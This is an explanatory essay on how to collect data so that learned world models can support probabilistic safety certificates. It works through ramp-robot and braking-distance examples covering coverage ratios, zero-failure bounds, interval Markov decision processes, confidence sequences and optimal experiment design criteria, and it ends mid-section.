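# Designing data collection so that learned world models can support safety guarantees

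## What a safety claim drawn from a learned model rests on

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state or observation from the current one and an action. A robot's planner can use a world model to compare possible actions. A controller can train on trajectories that the model generates, and engineers can test a finished controller inside the model before running it on real hardware, as developers of self-driving cars do with learned simulators. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe all three uses and warn that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because the harm depends on which decisions the errors affect.

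A safety guarantee computed from a world model carries over to the real environment only where the model is accurate enough. That accuracy depends on the data, and the data depend on which actions a person or rule chose to try during collection. Statisticians study how to make this choice in optimal experiment design, and control engineers do so in system identification. Their ideas also apply to learned world models, but supporting a safety claim can require quite different data from achieving a good overall fit.

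### A robot at the top of a ramp

A warehouse robot that carries boxes down a loading ramp can descend slowly or at full speed. Each descent produces one transition, which consists of a state (loaded, at the top of the ramp), an action (slow or full speed) and the state that follows (upright at the bottom, or on its side). The rule that chose the actions while the robot was logging transitions is the exploration policy, which many papers call the behaviour policy. Here it might be a cautious script that tries full speed on one descent in two hundred.

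Two kinds of uncertainty remain after data collection ends. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself. Whether a robot's wheel slips on a particular descent of a ramp depends on dust, load and chance, and no amount of data will make the next outcome certain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing how often wheels slip, and it is the only kind that recording more descents can reduce. If one robot in fifty tips over on the ramp, better data will improve the estimate of that rate but won't lower the rate itself.

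An uncertainty set contains all the models that the data have not ruled out at a stated confidence. Suppose the log leaves open any tipping rate from zero to 6%. The set then holds one model for each rate in that range, and a careful engineer checks the controller against the worst of them. (A model with many states needs such a range for every transition, which makes the statistics harder.)

A safety claim is a statement that a given policy keeps the chance or extent of a defined harm below a bound, for example, that a controller tips the robot over in fewer than one shift in a hundred. A certificate is the computed quantity or proof that establishes the claim if its stated assumptions hold. The claim applies only to the policy it names, so evidence that the robot is safe when it drives slowly down the ramp is not evidence about a controller that usually drives at full speed.

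### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should have quantitative guarantees produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit. For the ramp, the model would supply the tipping probabilities, the specification would require less than a 1% chance of a fall per shift, and the verifier would check whether the controller meets that requirement.

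In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, which lets it represent uncertainty about the right distribution. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number is in a permissible range. The proof is therefore about the policy and the model. The real environment enters only through a separate requirement that the model include every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible. If the model has the tipping rate wrong, even a valid proof may not hold for the real ramp.

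Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand, a proof covering a thousand steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of meeting the specification. The proof doesn't establish ε, which has to come from data and from assumptions about how the data relate to the conditions of use.

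The main argument for the framework is that testing alone is too weak, since any empirical evaluation assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will later meet. This is true, but relying on a learned world model requires the same assumption about its training data. The framework's proponents anticipate a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model well enough. They reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. I think this is a good defence of modelling, but it leaves open how to establish that a particular learned model is good enough for a particular claim.

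A world model written by a language model can pass mechanical checks and still misdescribe the system. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine small games into formal models, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checks, for example, whether probabilities sum to one. Only 28 matched the hand-written reference exactly. For one game, Claude Opus 5 added bid levels that the task had ruled out, producing a 101-state model in place of a compact reference. A planner using that model would have computed its safety quantities on those 101 states. The comparison penalises some harmless differences in how finely a model divides up its states, and Djaffal and colleagues did not measure the effect on planning, so 28 probably understates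 the number of usable models. Still, none of the models is supported by logged transitions, and a mechanical audit cannot substitute for that data.

ARIA, the British research agency that funds a programme on these ideas, has since dropped the programme's plan to build specialised AI systems and widened its work on verification tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI systems were improving so fast that the programme changed course. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and "surrounding assumptions". If proofs become easy to produce, gathering evidence that a model fits the world becomes a larger share of the work behind any guarantee about a physical system.

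### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the data represent the state-action pairs on which a claim relies. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the policy being certified spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the data. The coverage ratio, the usual measure, is the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) calls it single-policy concentrability. A ratio of 1 means that the data match the policy exactly, and larger values mean worse coverage.

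If the exploration policy and the new controller reach the top of the ramp equally often, the ratio for full speed depends only on how often each of them chooses it there. The cautious script chose it on 0.5% of its visits, so a controller that always goes at full speed has a ratio of 200. If the script had never tried full speed, the ratio would be infinite, and in that case, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the data alone could not support reliable improvement of the policy. The same survey describes coverage in a fixed dataset as "inherited, not constructed", but whoever designs the data collection can construct it.

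Covering every policy requires adequate data on all state-action pairs, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Covering one policy is a much weaker requirement, so an engineer who wants to certify one controller can ignore most of what the robot might do.

There are two problems. First, the engineer has to know the controller before gathering the data, but in practice an algorithm often derives the controller from the model afterwards. Second, the ratio depends partly on the unknown environment. The engineer can tell from the controller how often it chooses full speed once it is at the top of the ramp, but how often it gets there depends on the real dynamics, so the engineer usually has to estimate the ratio too.

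### Why a low average error is weak evidence

A model that predicts every slow descent perfectly and every fast descent wrongly would be right 99.5% of the time on data from the cautious script, but wrong every time for the controller that always goes at full speed. An average over the data weights each error by how often the exploration policy took that action, and the new controller takes actions at different frequencies.

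Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the damage scales. They considered the simplest procedure: gather data once, fit a model, and compute the best policy for that model. They then compared the real cost of the resulting policy with the real cost of any rival policy. If the planner solves its problem exactly, the excess cost is at most

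½ × (c₁ + c₂) × H × ε

where ε is the model's average prediction error on the data, c₁ is the coverage ratio of the learned policy, c₂ is that of the rival, and H converts prediction error into total cost. The bound is tight, meaning that there are examples in which the excess cost actually reaches it.

A numerical example shows how the ratios affect the bound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and each later step is discounted by a further 5%, the total cost cannot exceed 20 and H is 380. The model above is completely wrong on 0.5% of the data, so its average error is 0.01 on Ross and Bagnell's scale of 0 to 2. If both policies have a ratio of 1, the excess cost is at most 3.8. If the learned policy's ratio is 200 instead, the bound is about 380, which is useless because the total cost cannot exceed 20.

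Ross and Bagnell argue that a learned policy is likely to end up with such a bad ratio. Where data are thin, the model may badly underestimate the cost of some actions, and a planner that minimises cost will favour those actions. The optimiser therefore selects the errors that matter most, so they are not a random sample of the model's errors.

The experiments used a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In the hovering task, the gather-once procedure performed well with only one of the three exploration policies tested, and it was not possible to tell from the model's fit which data would be good enough. An iterative procedure, which takes half of each new batch of data from the exploration policy and half from running the current learned policy, performed well with all three. Its bound also does not depend on the learned policy's own coverage ratio. The drawback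 is that someone has to run a half-trained policy on the real system, where a crash can cause damage that it wouldn't in a simulator.

### Fifty trials without a failure

Suppose the robot has visited the top of the ramp 10,000 times. The cautious script chose full speed on 0.5% of those visits, which gives 50 fast descents, and the robot never fell. What can an engineer claim about the failure rate?

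If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 descents without a fall is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would make a record without falls even less likely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the general formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers the side effect. With n trials and an error probability α, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), which is about 5.8% for 50 trials and α = 0.05. Drug regulators use a quicker approximation, the rule of three, described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. It divides 3 by the number of patients, which gives 6% for 50 descents.

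At a fall rate of 5.8%, a controller that takes the fast descent 20 times in a row completes all of them without falling with probability 0.942²⁰, or about 30%. The bound on the probability of at least one fall is therefore about 70%. This is the footnote's (1 − ε)ⁿ, with ε now taken from data.

Now suppose only the exploration policy changes, so that it selects full speed on half of the visits, and the robot still never falls.

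| Share of visits at full speed | Fast descents | Coverage ratio | Bound for one descent | Bound for 20 descents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 200 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.06% | 1.2% |

Both rows have the same number of visits. The engineer can also calculate how much data a target bound requires: bringing the bound for 20 descents below 1% takes about 6,000 fast descents without a fall. The cautious script would need about 1.2 million visits to collect them, and the bolder one about 12,000.

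The 70% is the highest rate the data don't rule out. It would be a mistake to read it as a forecast, since the true rate could well be zero. Carter and Woolson warn against the opposite mistake, concluding that a treatment is harmless because a handful of patients were unhurt by it. Better coverage can also mean more falls, which the table leaves out. If the true rate were 5%, the bolder script would tip the robot over about 250 times during data collection.

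The arithmetic also assumes that every fast descent has the same chance of failure, independently of the others. Suppose that the brakes heat up on a fast descent and need ten minutes to cool. The cautious script almost never made two fast descents in succession, so its log has almost no data on hot brakes, and the bound for 20 descents in a row is wrong because the state omits brake temperature. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that calibrating a model's probabilities cannot repair missing variables or an incorrect structure. More isolated descents wouldn't help either. The engineer would have to log brake temperature or try fast descents back to back.

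### Four questions for any such claim

Before relying on a safety claim drawn from data, one can ask who chose the data, what the data established, which claim follows, and what assumption it depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, conclude that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles.

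The data came from the routes the company chose and the traffic on them. They establish an average failure rate over that mix of roads, but provide very little information about any situation that came up only a few times. The zero-failure formula supports the claim's "probably" at a confidence of about 63%; at 95%, the bound is three failures per million miles. The claim also assumes that the car will keep meeting the same conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this assumption could fail because people may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Miles driven before that happens provide no evidence about it.

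## Certifying a finite-state model from samples

With fifty descents of a ramp, the only unknown to bound is the probability of a fall. But most accidents involve several steps, each with its own unknown probability. For example, a warehouse robot might fall only after a wheel slips, so its risk of falling depends on how often its wheels slip and how often a slip leads to a fall.

The usual model for such a system is a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. That probability depends only on s and a, not on how the system reached s. Once a policy fixes the actions, P determines the probability that the system ever enters a failure state. The safety claim is that this probability is below a bound such as 1%. The engineer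 knows the states and actions but not P. Statistical model checking methods run such a system repeatedly and use the results to test a claim at a stated confidence.

### From counts to a worst case

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) sets out the standard procedure. The tester counts how often each action led from each state to each successor. If the robot took action a in state s 200 times and moved to s′ on 30 of them, the estimate of P(s, a, s′) is 15%. The tester then puts a confidence interval around each estimate, often a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every probability under which the observed count would not be too surprising. Each interval has a small chance of missing the true value, and these chances add up across the model. To keep the chance of any miss below δ, the tester builds each interval with an error probability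 of δ divided by the number of transitions.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. It represents an uncertainty set, which contains every process whose probabilities lie within the limits and sum to one. A state-action pair that never occurs in the data gets intervals from 0 to 1, so the set includes processes in which that action always leads directly to failure.

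Finally, the tester computes the highest failure probability that any process in the set could have. Let V(s) be that worst case from state s, with V = 1 in the failure state. In the other states

V(s) = max Σ p(s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the successors, and the maximum over all distributions p that respect the limits for the policy's action. Suppose that the robot can end up safe (limits 85–95%, V = 0), slipping (4–12%, V = 0.2) or fallen (0–3%, V = 1). The lower limits account for 89% of the probability. The worst case assigns the other 11% to the most harmful outcomes first, 3% to a fall and 8% to slipping, so V(s) is 0.03 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.054. A computer repeats this update across all states until the values settle.

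According to Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, until about a decade ago popular model checkers had no sound rule for deciding when the computed values had settled, and could report a value far from the true one. The standard iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would understate a risk. Newer methods also compute a value that approaches the answer from above, and stop when the two are close.

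Suppose a wheel slips on 10% of fast descents of the ramp and 2% of slips end in a fall, so the true risk is 0.002 per descent. In 1,000 ordinary descents, the tester would see about 100 slips and two falls. Upper limits that each have a 2.5% chance of being too low are 12.0% for a slip and 7.0% for a fall after a slip. Their product, 0.85%, bounds the risk with 95% confidence. Calculating the bound directly from two falls in 1,000 trials, without a model, gives a tighter limit of 0.63%, because the tester doesn't have to split the 5% chance of error between two limits or assume the worst about both steps at once. The interval model is still worth using when the engineer wants to assess a policy that nobody has run, or to collect data on slips and falls separately.

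### What "probably approximately correct" promises

A result is probably approximately correct (PAC) if the reported value lies within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the random sampling, so if many teams independently repeated the whole procedure, the expected fraction reporting an error larger than ε would be at most δ. The value of δ is separate from the risk of an accident. For example, an engineer can be 99% confident (δ = 0.01) that a robot falls on fewer than 0.5% of descents.

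Because the intervals hold for all transitions at once, the bound is valid for every policy, including one that a planner later derives from the same data. The engineer therefore doesn't need to know the controller before gathering data. The certificate remains valid when coverage is poor, but it can be useless, because the worst-case risk of a policy that relies on an untested action may be 100%.

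Making the limits valid for every policy sacrifices some precision. In a model with 50,000 transitions, splitting a δ of 5% equally leaves one in a million for each. If a transition never occurred in n attempts, its upper limit rises from about 3/n to about 14/n, so the tester needs nearly five times as many samples of that action to reach the same limit. This sample requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions. The need for separate samples of every relevant state-action pair is usually a greater burden.

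### How errors grow with the horizon

Engineers also want to know in advance how accurate a model must be. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, relates the error in one step to the error over a whole run. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give both the usual form and a sharper one. Let e be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, in any state the policy might visit. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the model has the costs right, then the predicted and true totals over H steps differ by at most

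e × H(H − 1) / 2

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a new error can occur at every step, and each error can affect all the costs that follow. When e is 0.001, the bound is 0.19 for 20 steps and about 500 for 1,000 steps. For 10,000 steps it is almost 50,000, which is uninformative because the total cost cannot exceed 10,000.

Lobel and Parr traced this excess to the usual proof, which counts another share e of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states, which is still at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. This lowers the bound for 10,000 steps to about 9,000, and they prove with a two-state example that the corresponding bound for discounted costs cannot be improved.

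The probability of failure grows more slowly than a total cost because an accident counts only once. If the system stays in the failure state after entering it, the overlap argument bounds the error in the failure probability by 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, which agrees with the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues. With e = 0.001, the bound is about 2% over 20 steps.

A single worst-case e makes the lemma useful for planning but weak as a certificate. After the 1,000 ordinary descents, e is about 0.05, because the chance that a slip ends in a fall could be 7% instead of 2%. Over two steps, the lemma allows the risk to be almost 10 percentage points above the estimate. The interval model gives 0.85% from the same data, since it accounts for how few descents involve a slip. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma that averages the error over the state-action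 pairs the policy visits inside the learned model. Each pair's error then counts in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair, which suggests that testers shouldn't sample every state equally.

### Where to spend the samples

Let a be the slip rate and b the rate of falls after a slip. The estimated risk is ab, and its variance is approximately

b² × a(1 − a) / n₁ + a² × b(1 − b) / n₂

where n₁ is the number of descents and n₂ the number of slips. The factors b² and a² come from the sensitivity of the risk, that is, how much ab changes when a or b changes slightly. With 1,000 descents and 100 slips, the standard error is about 0.0014 on a risk of 0.002, and 98% of the variance comes from having so few slips.

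Suppose the tester can start a run mid-slip, for example by releasing the robot on an oiled patch. For a fixed total number of samples, the variance is smallest when each kind of sample gets a share proportional to its sensitivity times the standard deviation of one observation. This product is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 for descents and 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.014 for slips, so the best split is 30% descents and 70% slips.

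| Collection of 1,100 samples | Descents | Slips | Standard error | 95% bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0014 | 0.85% |
| Split 30 to 70 | 330 | 770 | 0.0006 | 0.44% |
| Split evenly | 550 | 550 | 0.00065 | 0.46% |

The last column assumes that slips and falls appear at about their true rates. The tester would need about 5,500 descents to reach a standard error of 0.0006 with ordinary runs alone.

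The best split depends on a and b, which a tester would have to estimate from a pilot batch. Rough estimates are enough, because the even split is almost as good. Nearly all of the gain comes from starting runs mid-slip. If a staged slip costs more than an ordinary descent, the rule divides each share by the square root of its cost per sample.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a system: sampling any state-action pair directly, restarting only from the initial state and choosing actions from there, and having only a fixed log. The 30-to-70 split requires direct access. A tester who can only restart can still favour actions that lead to informative states, but one with a fixed log cannot choose what to sample.

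Testers who can restart can use the interval model to guide collection. In *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access*, Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2023) recompute the intervals after each batch and use them to choose actions for the next. The common rule takes the action with the highest upper bound on reward. They also tried taking the action with the highest lower bound, which keeps to actions that already work, and found good policies after fewer runs. That is sensible for performance, but a safety tester needs to look for actions that might fail. Applied to failure instead of reward, the common rule would send runs towards the actions that might be most dangerous, which is acceptable in a simulator or on a padded test ramp.

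### Choosing experiments automatically

*Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017) automated the choice of experiments for verifying a specific claim. Two of the researchers, Haesaert and Abate, had already used optimal experiment design to verify dynamical systems with noisy measurements, and the 2017 paper applied the idea to Markov decision processes whose unknown probabilities depend on a few parameters.

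First, PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the feasible set, which contains the parameter values that would make the claim true. The tester starts with a uniform distribution over the parameters and updates it by Bayes' rule as transition counts come in. The confidence C in the claim is the probability of the feasible set under the updated distribution. Unlike a PAC guarantee, C depends on the starting distribution.

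To choose the next experiment, the method takes each candidate policy, adds the transition counts that the policy would produce on average, and recomputes the confidence as C′. The predicted gain is

|0.5 − C′| − |0.5 − C|

which measures how far the experiment would move the tester towards a firm yes or no. The tester runs the policy with the largest gain and repeats the process. A parameter that doesn't affect the claim produces no gain, so the method doesn't select experiments to measure it.

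Polgreen and colleagues tried this on a small model in which the claim was true if a parameter lay between 0.369 and 0.75. They simulated systems with different true values and compared C with the right answer. The designed experiments gave smaller errors than a randomly chosen fixed policy or random actions at every step, except close to 0.369, where a small shift in the estimate moves much of the distribution across the boundary. If the true value is exactly 0.369, C should hover around one half however much data the tester collects. A robot whose real risk is just under the permitted limit will therefore take a lot of data to certify under any design.

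The method has two weaknesses for rare failures. It averages over possible outcomes before it recomputes the confidence, so it assigns no value to an experiment that would probably change nothing but has a small chance of overturning the conclusion. It also evaluates every candidate policy separately, and a model with two actions in each of 20 states has about a million policies. Polgreen and colleagues ran the method on models with up to 1,000 states but found that it scales poorly with the number of actions.

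### Getting more from the same counts

Many tools for statistical model checking built their intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) on both sides of the estimate. The margin depends on the number of samples but not on the estimate, so an event seen in 2% of trials gets the same margin as one seen in 50%. For two falls in 100 slips, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 15.6%, while Clopper–Pearson gives 7.0%. At the same fall rate, it would take about 730 slips to get a limit of 7.0% from Hoeffding's inequality.

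In *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), switching to Clopper–Pearson reduced the number of samples required on standard benchmarks by an average factor of 1.28. That figure is for the worst case, in which an event happens half the time, so it understates the benefit for rare failures.

Leaving out transitions that cannot affect the claim saved far more samples. If every route from a state leads to failure, or none does, its exact probabilities don't matter. The same holds inside a group of states where the controller can always get from any state to any other, because only the exits affect the result. Meggendorfer and colleagues allocate none of the error budget δ to such transitions, and they merge some chains of steps into one. On nine benchmark claims, their combined improvements matched the precision of the older method with between 2 and 134 times fewer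 samples, in the best case 455 instead of 61,140.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% error rate only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. A tester who wants to show that a risk is below 1% will naturally check the bound after each batch and stop once it is low enough, but every extra look adds another chance that an unlucky streak produces a wrong interval. With two evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is about 8%, and with ten it is about 19%.

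Kueffner and colleagues prove that, at a strict enough confidence level, there are transition probabilities for which a tester who keeps checking the usual confidence intervals indefinitely is certain to find one that excludes the true probability. They also found that six earlier methods for Markov decision processes reused the full allowed error probability at every check, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

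A confidence sequence fixes this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest way to build one is to divide δ among the looks at the data. If δ is 5% and the k-th look gets a share proportional to 1/k², the allowed error is 3.0% at the first look, 0.76% at the second, 0.34% at the third and so on, for a total of 5%. This is valid but makes the intervals wider than necessary, because the looks share most of their data and the method ignores that overlap.

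A better construction uses bets. For each candidate fall rate q, imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and uses earlier runs to assign probabilities to the outcomes of the next. After each run, the gambler multiplies the stake by the probability they gave the actual outcome, divided by its probability under q. If q is the true rate, the game is fair, so the expected stake stays at 1, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 at one in twenty. The tester discards every q against which the stake has ever reached 20. With at least 95% probability, the tester never discards the true rate, however often they check the results.

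After 50 descents without a fall, a confidence sequence that starts with equal weight on every fall rate can rule out only rates above 12.9%. If the engineer fixed the number of descents beforehand, the bound is 5.8%. The confidence sequence needs about 130 descents without a fall to match it.

Kueffner and colleagues tested 20 combinations of methods on 16 benchmark models. The only earlier approach they knew to be sound needed, on average, 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model. Their own best method, which tests the value of the claim directly instead of estimating each transition, needed 1.3 times as many as the best for each model. Some of the gap was due to the older approach's loose intervals and infrequent checks of the data. With Clopper–Pearson intervals and a better schedule of checks, it needed about six times as many samples as the best.

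### Too many states, and states nobody recorded

According to Brázdil and colleagues, standard value iteration runs out of time or memory on systems with more than a few million states. They can handle some larger models by building only the states that affect the bound. Continuous systems reach this limit quickly. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, which divides the continuous space into regions and treats each region as a state. Splitting each of the 21 state variables in Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter into just two ranges would give 2.1 million regions.

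A model can fit in memory and still have too little data behind it for a useful guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of a Mars rover that chose its actions uniformly at random, then used intervals estimated from those runs to bound the best policy's chance of completing its task. In a version with 1.7 million states, the bounds were 0 and 0.88. The rover communicates over unreliable satellite channels, and its chance of getting a message through at each position is a known combination of a few unknown reliabilities. When the researchers considered only values of those reliabilities consistent with all the intervals, the same runs gave bounds of 0.60 and 0.64.

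This works only if the assumed relationship is right, which the tester can partly check from the data. If no set of reliabilities fits all the intervals, that is evidence against the assumed relationship, but a wrong relationship that happens to fit would go unnoticed.

The engineer also has to know which transitions are possible. A robot that repeats a manoeuvre forever is certain to fail eventually if each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, but it will never fail if that chance is zero. No finite number of runs can distinguish the two cases. Kueffner and colleagues therefore assume that the tester knows the possible successors of each action, or at least a lower limit on every non-zero probability. Over a fixed number of steps, however, the upper limits from the data are enough to bound the chance of failure.

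Bahmani and colleagues show that when the interval for a transition's probability includes both zero and positive values, it also complicates claims about recurring behaviour, such as a robot repeatedly returning to its charger. In the worst case the transition may not exist, which can change where the robot can go. Schnitzer and colleagues note that if the possible successors are known, one can replace a lower limit of zero with a tiny positive number. This replacement adds an assumption that the counts didn't establish.

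Finally, the procedure assumes that the tester records the full state, unlike the ramp log, which omitted brake temperature. Suppose a slip ends in a fall 1% of the time with cold brakes and 6% of the time with hot ones, and the brakes are hot in one out of five slips in the data. The estimate then converges to 2%, but the true rate is 6% under a controller that keeps the brakes hot.

The 30-to-70 split would make this worse. About 33 of its 770 slips are natural and 737 are staged, and a robot released on an oiled patch probably has cold brakes. The estimate would fall to about 1%, half the true rate for ordinary runs, and its small standard error would make it look reliable. The tester could compare natural with staged slips, but 33 natural slips are too few to tell 2% from 1%. That comparison would need roughly a thousand natural slips, or about 10,000 ordinary descents.

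## Optimal design criteria worked on a braking test

When a tester estimates every transition probability separately, samples of one action don't help to estimate the effects of another. A model built on a formula can use data from one condition to predict what happens in another. For example, if a car's braking distance follows a known curve with two unknown coefficients, stops from 10 m/s help to predict a stop from 30 m/s. An engineer can therefore make claims about untested speeds, but the precision of those claims depends heavily on which speeds the engineer tested. Optimal experiment design helps the engineer choose which speeds to test.

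Take a car whose average braking distance in metres, from a speed of v metres per second, is

θ₁v + θ₂v²

The first coefficient is the delay in seconds before the brakes take effect, and the second is one divided by twice the deceleration. Individual stopping distances vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1 m. The engineer can run 100 stops and wants to support the claim that the car stops within 80 m, on average, from 30 m/s (108 km/h). Suppose the true values are 0.5 and 0.07, so the true average distance is 78 m and the claim is correct. The engineer doesn't know this, and has a log from ordinary driving in which half of the stops are from 10 m/s and half from 15 m/s.

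### The information matrix

Write f(v) for the pair (v, v²). The information matrix adds up one term for each stop:

M = Σ f(v) f(v)ᵀ / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, here 1 m. In this example M is a 2 × 2 table containing the sums of v², v³ and v⁴ over all the stops. Its inverse is the covariance matrix of the least-squares estimates, so a "large" M means precise estimates. As Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) explain in *Optimal experimental design*, M does not depend on the unknown coefficients when the model is linear in them, as this one is. The engineer can therefore calculate the precision of a test plan before anyone drives the car.

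For the ordinary-driving log, the standard errors are 0.046 for θ₁ and 0.0034 for θ₂. The variance of the predicted distance at speed v is f(v)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(v), which is 2.9 at 30 m/s, so the standard error there is 1.70 m. The log has stops at only two speeds, so the fitted curve passes through the average distance at each, and the prediction at 30 m/s is eight times the average at 15 m/s minus nine times the average at 10 m/s. Each average is accurate to about 0.14 m, but multiplying them by eight and nine raises the standard error of the prediction to 1.70 m.

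The matrix also gives a confidence ellipsoid, which is the uncertainty set for this kind of model. At 95% confidence, and with the noise level known, it contains every pair of coefficients θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ − θ̂) ≤ 5.99

where θ̂ is the estimate. With two coefficients, the ellipsoid is an ellipse. For the ordinary-driving log it is long and thin, because a longer delay combined with stronger brakes fits the data almost as well. Moving one standard error along its long axis changes the predicted distance by 0.13 m at 10 m/s and 0.06 m at 15 m/s, but by 1.6 m at 30 m/s. The log is nearly silent about exactly the combination of coefficients on which the claim depends.

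A one-sided 95% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. If the estimate equals the true 78 m, the bound is 80.8 m, so the engineer cannot support a true claim.

### Matching the criterion to the claim

One test plan may determine θ₁ better and another θ₂, so comparing plans requires reducing M to a single number. Statisticians name the usual ways to do this by letter. The right choice depends on what the engineer wants to claim. In the examples below, the test track limits speed to 20 m/s.

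D-optimality maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the area of the ellipse. It suits a claim about all the coefficients jointly, for instance when the controller's speed is not yet decided. The ellipse gives a margin around the curve that holds at every speed at once, but the margin is 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.645. In the D-optimal plan, half of the stops are from 10 m/s and half are from 20 m/s. Its standard error at 30 m/s is 0.60 m, which lowers the one-sided bound to 79.0 m, inside the 80 m limit. Ordinary driving would need about 800 stops to match it.

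A-optimality minimises the average variance of the separate estimates. An engineer might use it to show that the delay and the deceleration each meet a specification. Huan and colleagues point out that rescaling the coefficients can change an A-optimal design but not a D-optimal one. With speed in metres per second, the A-optimal plan makes 85% of its stops from 8.3 m/s. If the engineer instead records speed as a fraction of the 20 m/s limit, that share falls to 76%.

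E-optimality minimises the variance of the combination of coefficients that the data determine worst. This matters when a planner will search the finished model for good actions, because Ross and Bagnell's argument that planners favour a model's errors suggests that the planner will choose actions that depend on this combination. The choice of units affects this criterion too, and with speed in metres per second its plan is almost identical to the A-optimal one.

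G-optimality minimises the largest variance of any prediction over a stated range. It suits claims such as "the model is accurate at every speed up to 20 m/s", which a simulator might need. The c-criterion minimises the variance of one chosen quantity, here the distance at 30 m/s, or 30θ₁ + 900θ₂. The c-optimal plan makes about 53% of its stops from 8.3 m/s and the rest from 20 m/s, which gives a standard error of 0.59 m.

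| Plan for 100 stops | Error in θ₁ | Error in θ₂ | Error at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving: half at 10, half at 15 m/s | 0.046 | 0.0034 | 1.70 m |
| D-optimal: half at 10, half at 20 | 0.029 | 0.0016 | 0.60 m |
| A-optimal: 85% at 8.3, the rest at 20 | 0.024 | 0.0016 | 0.80 m |
| c-optimal: 53% at 8.3, the rest at 20 | 0.029 | 0.0015 | 0.59 m |
| All at 30, without the speed limit | undetermined | undetermined | 0.10 m |

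The D-optimal plan is so close to the c-optimal one that an engineer with several claims to support would lose little by choosing it. The range of test speeds matters far more than the choice between the two criteria. If the track allowed speeds up to 25 m/s instead of 20 m/s, the lowest achievable standard error at 30 m/s would fall from 0.59 m to 0.26 m.

The last row shows the best plan under the c-criterion, with all hundred stops made from 30 m/s. *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (Broniatowski and Celant, 2014) notes that if the point of interest lies within the testable range, the best plan puts every run there. This plan gives a standard error of 0.10 m at 30 m/s, but it cannot separate the two coefficients. A car with no delay and weaker brakes could have the same 78 m average as one with a full second of delay and stronger brakes, yet the two would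 need 35 m and 41 m to stop from 20 m/s. The determinant of M is therefore zero, and the D-criterion gives the plan its lowest possible score. That score is appropriate if an engineer wants a general model of the car, but irrelevant if the data only have to support the claim at 30 m/s.

### Checking a plan against all the others

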